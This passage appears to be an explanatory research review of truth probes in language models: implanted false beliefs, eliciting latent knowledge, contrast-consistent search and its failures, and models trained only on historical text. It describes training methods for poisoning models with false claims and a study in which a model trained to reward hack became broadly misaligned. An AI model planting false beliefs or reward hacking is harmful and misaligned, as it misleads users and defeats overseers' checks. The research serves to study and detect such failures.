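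The knuckle myth probably counts as a subtle claim, since it sounds plausible and conflicts mainly with a few medical findings. Ordinary probes mostly classified subtle claims as true, but the adversarial probes could still distinguish them from true ones.

### Why prompts fool some probes

A persuasive prompt also led the ordinary probes to classify most implanted claims as true. This seems to contradict the role-play results, in which a prompt describing Darwin barely changed how a probe scored the errors of his time. Both experiments used Llama 3.3 70B, but the set-ups differed in several ways:

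| | Implanted claims | Role-play |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Argues for one particular claim | Describes a character |
| Statement scored | The model's answer to a multiple-choice question | A sentence in the user's message |
| Result measured | How often the probe reverses its classification | How far the average score moves |

The content of the prompt is a more likely explanation than the position of the statement. A description of Darwin need not mention the aether, whereas the other prompts argued directly for the claim being tested, and Schouten and colleagues had already found that a preceding statement can change a probe's score for the next one. Position is probably not the cause, because Sturgeon and colleagues' results did not change significantly when they rescored their statements with the method used for implanted claims.

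The multiple-choice format may matter too. The probe reads the activations at an answer such as "B", so it could be detecting whether the model would give that answer to that prompt. Lu's finding that probes often follow a model's own verdict makes this plausible. When Slocum and colleagues tested the implanted claims in ordinary conversation instead, the probes classified them as true less often. The probes also classified the same falsehoods as true fairly often in the unmodified model, which suggests that the probes worked less well in conversation.

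A different way of reading activations supports the view that prompts alone don't make a model believe a false claim. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, translated the middle-layer activations of Qwen3-8B into the words they would make more likely, and measured how strongly words like "false" and "wrong" appeared. In the original model, these words appeared much more strongly when the prompt contained a false claim than when it didn't. In models trained on documents about one false claim, they also appeared more strongly for other false claims, but not for the claim the model was trained on.

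Sutradhar and Roger then trained a single model on documents about thousands of false claims, each preceded by a tag stating the claim. Afterwards, they put claims the model had never seen into the tag. On simple questions, the share of answers that treated such a claim as the model's own knowledge rose from 9% in the original model to 86% after training on 10,000 claims. Words for falsehood also almost disappeared from the activations. But when challenged, this model gave up the claims more easily than models trained on documents about each one. A model can therefore hold a claim weakly even when it has no internal sign that the claim is false.

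### Documents that say they are false

People often see popular myths alongside warnings that they are untrue. Slocum and colleagues tested whether such warnings stop a model from learning a claim by putting one at the top of every synthetic document. One version of the warning stated only that the document was written to make language models believe something false. Another also identified the false parts.

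The warnings weakened belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on the others. The models could process the warnings, since they easily identified the documents as untrustworthy when asked. They either didn't use this ability during training or learned the claims in spite of it.

A different instruction, to pretend that a false description of the world was true, did prevent learning. After training on conversations that began with this instruction, the model stopped giving the false answers once the instruction was removed. The researchers suggest that training changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers. Alternatively, the model may have been able to predict the conversations by copying from the description, which made storing the claim less necessary. Copying is probably not the whole explanation, because the more detailed warnings also summarised the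 false claims and the models still learned most of them. The instruction to pretend was less effective in documents than in conversations.

These results don't show that debunking a myth teaches it to a model, because the study did not test articles that debunk myths. Below the warning, each document in the study argued for the false claim throughout, much like a misleading social media post with a label attached, whereas an article that debunks the knuckle myth is mostly evidence against it.

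### How implanted claims differ from popular beliefs

The false text in these experiments was unusually concentrated, though the amount was not enormous. Twenty million tokens would be 0.002% of a trillion-token training corpus, but synthetic documents made up half of the extra training. All the documents about a claim also agreed with each other, whereas in ordinary text the knuckle myth appears among corrections, jokes and reports of what other people think. The synthetic documents gave no sign that one group believed the claim and another rejected it, so these experiments can't show how a model represents a belief that belongs to a particular group.

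Such narrow training can leave traces of its subject throughout a model. When Slocum and colleagues trained models without ordinary web text, the models' activations changed in ways that revealed information about the implanted claim, even on unrelated pages. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) studied the same effect with five false claims, including the one about cakes. A myth learned gradually from a whole corpus probably wouldn't leave such an obvious trace.

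Training a finished chat model on synthetic documents can also distort its judgments about what is real, even on unrelated subjects. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, asked models whether various things existed. The original Qwen3-14B gave the Tyrell Corporation, a company from the film *Blade Runner*, a 3% chance of being real, which rose to 53% after training on documents about an unrelated subject. A related, apparently anonymous forum post, *what happens when you train models on false facts*, reports that such training made true and false statements harder to separate with a linear boundary.

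This could make probe results on implanted claims less reliable, but it can't easily explain the main result. A general blurring would bring the scores of true and false statements closer together, whereas the ordinary probes reversed their order. Slocum and colleagues also started each document with a tag, and Nutter and colleagues found that this kind of tag removed much of the damage.

To imitate pretraining more closely, Nutter and colleagues trained the base model on the documents and then added the resulting change in weights to the chat model. The Tyrell Corporation's score rose only to 18%. When used to implant five false facts, this method worked slightly less well than training the chat model directly (82 against 93 out of 100), but it avoided 73% of the drift towards treating made-up things as real. A model can therefore acquire false beliefs without most of that drift, and some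 of what researchers see in implanted models may come from adding the documents after chat training.

But adding documents earlier doesn't guarantee a deep change. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) added documents before the final stages of training. These described reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, as acceptable. The model then described reward hacking favourably, but when further training taught it to reward hack, it still became broadly misaligned, as if it continued to associate the practice with bad behaviour. They conclude that synthetic documents add new associations predictably but don't easily override old ones.

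Similarly, a model can give a false answer without relying on it in decisions. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) trained eight models on 1,000 short statements of each false claim, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". In direct comparisons of the two answers, the models favored the false capital in 96% to 100% of cases. But when the researchers used the models' yes-or-no answers about groups of cities to choose a capital from eight cards, the result was the false capital only 3% to 21% of the time. Short, repetitive statements are a weaker form of training than varied documents, which may explain part of the gap.

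Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation, which is closer to a popular belief. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. Police had actually taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires. After models were trained on the posts, 15 of their 36 accounts of the fires included a claim of arson arrests, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Only seven of those 15 accounts gave the number 183.

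In a second experiment, the researchers varied the number and the wording separately. Passages that gave the correct figure of 24 but called the charges "arrests for arson" led models to assert arson arrests in 58% of answers. Passages that gave the incorrect figure of 183 but described the charges correctly never led models to make that claim. The models had learned the false relation between the people and the fires separately from the number. The study measured only what the models wrote and which answers they preferred, so it is not known whether a truth probe would classify the arson story as true.

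## Can a model's own view be found where most people are wrong?

Researchers who implant false claims in a model know the claims are false because they made them up. But when nearly everyone believes a falsehood, the people who label a probe's training statements probably believe it too, so they label it true. Medical studies can correct the label for the myth that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, but nobody can correct the labels for undiscovered errors, where a model's own view would be most useful.

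### Two ways to fit the same labels

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu describe this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a 2021 report for the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. If researchers train a system to answer questions about what a model knows, and reward it when its answers match those of human labellers, the system could learn either to report the model's knowledge or to predict what a person would answer. Both strategies give the same answers wherever the labellers are right, so researchers can't tell from those labels which one the system has learned. Where the labellers are wrong, the system earns more reward by predicting their answers.

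*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) describes the goal as finding patterns in a model's activations that track the truth even when its output is misleading. The main difficulty is finding patterns that still work on questions whose answers people can't check.

A similar ambiguity arises in ordinary prompts. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) gave models examples of obviously true claims and obviously false ones, such as that the Renaissance began in Japan. It then tested them on common misconceptions and on surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury is longer than its year. A model could fit the examples either by accepting what is true or by accepting what sounds true. During pretraining, the models switched back and forth between these rules, so more training did not steadily improve their judgement. But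 astronomers have written about Mercury's day, so a model could pass this test by following experts.

### Searching for truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid human labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search or CCS, starts with a yes-or-no question such as "Are cats mammals?" and makes two texts from it, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". It records the model's activations for both. It then subtracts the average for all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts, to remove differences that come only from the last word. Finally, it fits a probe that makes this loss as small as possible:

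loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [min(p(yes), p(no))]²

Here p(yes) is the probability the probe gives to the text ending in "Yes", and p(no) is the same for "No". The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for contradictory answers. The second term penalises a probe for giving both answers a probability near 0.5. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.01, one that gives 0.5 to both has a loss of 0.25, and one that gives 0.9 to both has a loss of 1.45.

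Swapping the two probabilities on every question doesn't change the loss, so researchers still need some labelled answers to decide which end of the direction means "true". On ten sets of questions, CCS was more accurate overall than asking the model directly. But people mostly answered those questions correctly, so researchers still couldn't tell whether CCS had found what is true or what people commonly believe.

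Burns recognised this problem and argued that a model probably has only a few features that behave like truth. It is often useful for a model to represent whether a claim is true and whether a typical person would think so, but rarely what Bill Gates would think, unless the prompt asks about him. Researchers could therefore find one such feature and search for others that differ from it to get a short list. Burns guessed that one to three bits of information would then pick out the model's own view, which means a list of two to eight candidates.

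Questions that no person can answer might supply one of those bits. On these questions, a feature for human opinion should stay near 50%, while a feature for the model's own view should be confident if the model knows the answer. Researchers could use this difference to identify the feature for the model's own view, then apply that feature to popular myths. The questions would have to be too hard even for experts, because a feature for expert opinion would also be confident on many questions that most people can't answer.

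Burns also suspected that the models of 2022 represented only what a person would say is true, and that a separate view would appear only in more capable models. If so, even a perfect search of the 2022 models would have found no separate view.

### Why consistency is not enough

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy the CCS loss. Choose a feature h that equals 1 for some questions and 0 for the others. It could be whether most people would answer yes, or whether the question has an even number of letters. Now set p(yes) = h and p(no) = 1 − h:

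- First term: [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = (h − h)² = 0
- Second term: either h or 1 − h is 0, so the smaller of the two is 0

The loss is zero, its minimum, whatever h represents. However, the proof doesn't show that a linear probe can compute every such feature from real activations, or that training would find it. The feature a probe learns depends on the wording of the prompt, how the probe is fitted and what stands out in the activations.

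CCS therefore tests only one part of what would make a representation a belief. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four requirements: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. CCS checks a simple form of coherence. It doesn't check use, which requires the model to rely on the representation to produce its output.

Farquhar and colleagues gave film reviews to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and used CCS to classify them as positive or negative. When they ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, accuracy on the reviews fell to chance (50%). Many of the probes instead identified the added word perfectly.

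Farquhar and colleagues then replaced the random word with an opinion. The prompt described a character, Alice, as an expert whom everyone copies, and stated at random that she thought the review was positive or negative. The probes accurately predicted Alice's opinion but not whether the review was actually positive. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes might not have detected an opinion. Alice's verdict and the proposed answer each contained the word "positive" or "negative", so a probe could have relied on whether the two words matched.

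That explanation doesn't fit another experiment, in which Alice had not yet given an answer for the text being tested. The model classified short texts by topic after reading examples of Alice's answers. Alice was right about everything except companies, which she misclassified because she disliked capitalism. When the next text was about a company, almost half of the CCS probes predicted the wrong answer that Alice would give. The probes differed only in their random starting values. Two other unsupervised methods remained accurate.

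Prompt wording also mattered on TruthfulQA. Chinchilla's probes did better when the prompt included instructions to read each question literally and avoid common myths. The differences were less systematic in other models. Choosing the prompt that gives the highest accuracy requires knowing which answers are true.

### How many features behave like truth?

Farquhar and colleagues also rejected Burns's argument that such features are few. Representing the beliefs of many groups and famous people is useful for predicting the internet text a model is trained on. Each set of beliefs can be consistent, so more consistency checks might not rule out these features. Sturgeon and colleagues found a separate direction for the beliefs of a past period, which may be one such feature.

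The experiments with Alice don't settle this disagreement, because their prompts mention her, and Burns's argument allowed for a model to represent a particular person's opinion when the prompt mentions that person. A search using prompts without such a character is therefore a better test.

In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger (2023) ran CCS repeatedly on the same models, requiring each new probe to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Even after 20 rounds, average accuracy had fallen only slightly. In UnifiedQA, a model trained to answer questions, removing the first direction lowered accuracy from 92% to 91%.

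Combinations of these directions often worked well too. If each of 20 directions can be included or left out, there are 2²⁰ (about a million) combinations, so choosing one takes 20 bits, far more than the one to three that Burns expected. Random probes also did surprisingly well, averaging 75% accuracy on some easy datasets, partly because researchers reverse a probe's answers when it scores below 50%.

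But the 20 directions may each have captured part of the same signal rather than a different view. One of the developers of CCS replied that directions which sort statements into true and false in the same way are roughly equivalent. One of Roger's own results supports this. When he removed the single direction running from the average of the false statements to the average of the true ones, both CCS and supervised probes fell to chance.

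For popular errors, it matters whether the directions give different answers when the truth and common opinion differ. Roger could not test this because his questions had well-established answers. His results also don't show how many different opinions the model represents.

### Models trained to be wrong for one character

Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models to give wrong answers in a known situation, so that they could check whether a probe still found the truth. On 12 kinds of question, the models learned to answer by a false rule when the prompt named Bob and correctly when it named a different character. For example, Bob thinks that every city east of Greenwich is in the northern hemisphere, so he would place Sydney there. Bob's mistakes follow a rule, as do the coherent errors in Krestnikov's experiments.

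The researchers trained probes only on the truthful character's questions, where the correct answer and the model's answer were the same. A probe could therefore have learned to detect either one. When they applied the probes to Bob's questions, those in the middle layers usually gave the correct answer although the model was about to give the wrong one. Probes in later layers sometimes followed Bob. They measured success with this formula:

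share recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the score of a probe trained on Bob's wrong answers, and the ceiling is the score of one trained on correct answers for the truthful character. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between them. In a harder test, the researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of the truthful character's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The floor was 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87. The best method scored 0.79, recovering about 75% of the gap.

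Unsupervised probes did worse, especially when the researchers used them as their inventors intended:

| Method | Fitted on easy questions from the truthful character | Fitted on all questions, including Bob's |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | 54% | 15% |
| Largest direction of difference between the two answers | 54% | 36% |

CCS lost most of its success here when questions nobody can label were included, even though its supposed advantage was that researchers could fit it on such questions. It also depended on uniform wording. When the questions for one model came in many phrasings, CCS recovered nothing, while a supervised probe still recovered 70%.

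These experiments are good evidence that a model can give a consistently wrong answer while its middle layers represent the right one. But their design made that outcome fairly likely, because the models could already answer many of the questions and the researchers changed relatively few weights to add Bob's errors. When they retrained all the weights, the best method's recovery in the harder test fell from 76% to 69% in the models they compared. Popular myths also differ from Bob's errors, because a model learns them throughout pretraining and no name in the text marks them as errors.

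The missing name also limits another method. Mallen and colleagues used unusual patterns in probe scores to separate Bob's questions from the truthful character's without any labelled errors, reaching an AUROC of up to 0.95. When asked about a popular myth, the model may process the question in its usual way, so there may be nothing unusual to detect.

### When another feature stands out more than truth

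*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) tested a wider range of methods under less favourable conditions. Some methods, including CCS and prompts in which the model repeatedly labelled its own examples, were given no labels. Others learned from easy questions with reliable labels, which were comparisons of two numbers, in the hope that what they learned would carry over to harder questions.

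In the first test, Llama 3.1 8B judged correct and incorrect solutions to school mathematics problems. The researchers added a distracting feature to one of each pair of solutions at random, so it gave no information about which was right:

| Feature added | Effect on the accuracy of most methods |
|---|---|
| A character agrees with the solution | Fell by more than 10 percentage points |
| Extra punctuation | Stayed within 5 points |
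| Past or future tense | Stayed within 2 points |

The character's agreement interfered most with finding the model's own view, presumably because it stands out most in the model's activations. That is discouraging for doing so with popular myths, since many people agree with them.

The second test used comments from a fact-checking website, each labelled for accuracy and, separately, for political leaning. With a prompt about political leaning, every method's output mostly matched the political labels. With a prompt about accuracy, all but one method, which combined many probes, still matched the political labels better than the accuracy labels. The methods trained on labelled number comparisons also failed, so correct labels on easy questions were not enough to make a method track accuracy here.

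CCS also did significantly worse when every mathematics solution it was trained on was correct. This could matter when training it on widely accepted claims, most of which would be true. But CCS did as well as usual or better when every solution was wrong, which surprised the researchers.

The last test mixed mathematics problems with political value judgements, which have no factual answer. A good method should have given confident scores on the mathematics and uncertain scores on the politics, but all the methods tested spread their scores almost as widely on the political statements as on the mathematical ones. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a summary by the same team, reports that one method classified all the politically liberal answers as correct. A confident score on a disputed question is therefore weak evidence that the model knows the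 answer.

Combining unsupervised methods with easy labelled questions, or combining many probes, sometimes helped, but not reliably. Canavan and colleagues also warn that such failures might go unnoticed in practice, because people use these methods when they have no answers to check the results against. None of the tests used popular misconceptions, or a distracting feature that usually agrees with the truth, as common belief does.

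### Models that stop in the past

Another way to avoid current labels is to use errors that people have since corrected. In 1930, for example, biologists generally thought that human cells had 48 chromosomes, and researchers didn't show that the number is 46 until 1956. If a model is trained only on text from 1930 or earlier, its training data can't include the correction, but today's researchers know the right answer. A modern model is unsuitable for this test because its training data includes both the old belief and the correction.

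Several groups have trained models of this kind from scratch. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues built TypewriterLM (*A Language Model from 1913*, 2026), and Levine, Duvenaud and Radford built the largest such model they knew of (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). Liu trained a model on classical Chinese (*Lüshi-1840*, 2026). *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents Polish models trained on text from before 1918 and describes Ranke-4B, a family of models with several cutoff dates.

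| Model | Intended cutoff | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Lüshi-1840 | 1840 | 1 billion |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.2 billion |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion |
| Ranke-4B | 1913 to 1946 | 4 billion |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion |

So far, researchers have mainly measured these models' surprise at later events, meaning how little probability a model gives to a description of each event. Luo and colleagues used 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 and found that the historical models' surprise rose for events after their cutoffs, while a modern Llama model's surprise changed much less over time. Levine and colleagues also tested whether talkie could write computer programs after seeing a few examples, and it could write only very simple ones. An article on the website AI Productivity, *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?*,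 describes Michael Hla's attempt to have a model work out quantum mechanics from older science.

No published study seems to have trained truth probes on such a model and applied them to claims that were later overturned. One could do so as follows:

1. Train a probe on claims that people accepted in 1930 and still accept, along with false claims that they rejected then and still reject.
2. Collect pairs of claims that most experts rejected in 1930, only one of which later proved true. One pair might be that the continents move and that intelligent beings built canals on Mars.
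3. Count how often the probe gives the true claim the higher score.

A probe for the common opinion of 1930 should do little better than chance, because experts at the time rejected both claims in each pair. Suppose a probe ranks 120 of 200 pairs correctly. Chance would give about 100, with a standard deviation of about 7, so luck would be unlikely to explain the result. The probe also could not have learned the answers from today's opinions if the training data contained no text from after 1930.

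### Keeping later text out

In practice, later text is hard to exclude. An early version of talkie contained information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933. The current version still contains some details about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Modern introductions, footnotes and wrong dates in library records can let later information in.

Liu reports that he dated many books in his first collection by the first dynasty name in their opening lines, which led him to mistake the surname of Liang Qichao, a writer who died in 1929, for the sixth-century Liang dynasty. After he cleaned the collection, it still contained at least four books that seem to date from after 1840, and a medical classic with 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor.

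Even so, events after 1840 were 1.38 times as surprising to Liu's model as events up to 1820, relative to a modern model. None of his tests on the model revealed the later text that he had found in its training data. A model can therefore seem ignorant of later history even when its training data contains the answer to a particular question. Researchers would have to search the training text for each claim they planned to test.

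A small leak would not explain every result. A probe that ranked leaked pairs correctly and guessed on the rest would need 40 of the 200 pairs to be leaked to get 120 right (40 + 160/2). Chat training is another possible source of leaks, since Levine and colleagues used current Claude models to train talkie's chat version. Researchers can avoid this by probing the base model.

### What the test could show

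A good score would be strong evidence that a probe can detect more than majority opinion. It would not prove that the probe detects truth, because a few people at the time argued for the claims that later proved true. Those people may have written more carefully or been right more often about other things, and the probe might detect those traits instead. Researchers could reduce this problem by choosing pairs of claims whose supporters were similar in number and standing. They would also need a causal intervention to check whether the model uses what the probe detects.

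A poor score would be harder to interpret, because the text available in 1930 may have contained too little evidence for anyone to work out the right number of chromosomes. Continental drift is a more informative case, because Alfred Wegener had already published evidence for it, such as matching fossils on both sides of the Atlantic. If a probe favoured neither claim in pairs like this, the model might have had the evidence and failed to use it.

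The model might also be too weak to use it. On an easy school science test, TypewriterLM scored 43.3% and talkie 55.8%, while a modern model with only 4 billion parameters scored 77.4%. Levine and colleagues trained a second model with talkie's design on recent web text, and it would be a useful control. If the probes worked on undisputed claims in both models but ranked the later discoveries correctly only in the one trained on recent text, the most likely explanation would be that the probes follow what the training text reports.

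Models with different training cutoffs could show how a probe's scores change as evidence builds up. For example, astronomers came to accept in the 1920s that other galaxies exist beyond the Milky Way. If the score for this claim rose only once most of the training text treated it as true, the probe would seem to track opinion. If the score rose earlier, while most writers still disagreed, it might reflect the evidence. Liu's experiments show that such comparisons are feasible. When he added later court records to a smaller model's training text, its relative surprise at events after 1840 fell from 1.33 to 1.16.

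The results might still not apply to the knuckle myth, because a modern model's training text contains both the myth and the medical findings against it, so the model only has to favour the better of the two claims. A model trained only on text up to 1930 may have to reach a conclusion that few or none of its sources had reached.
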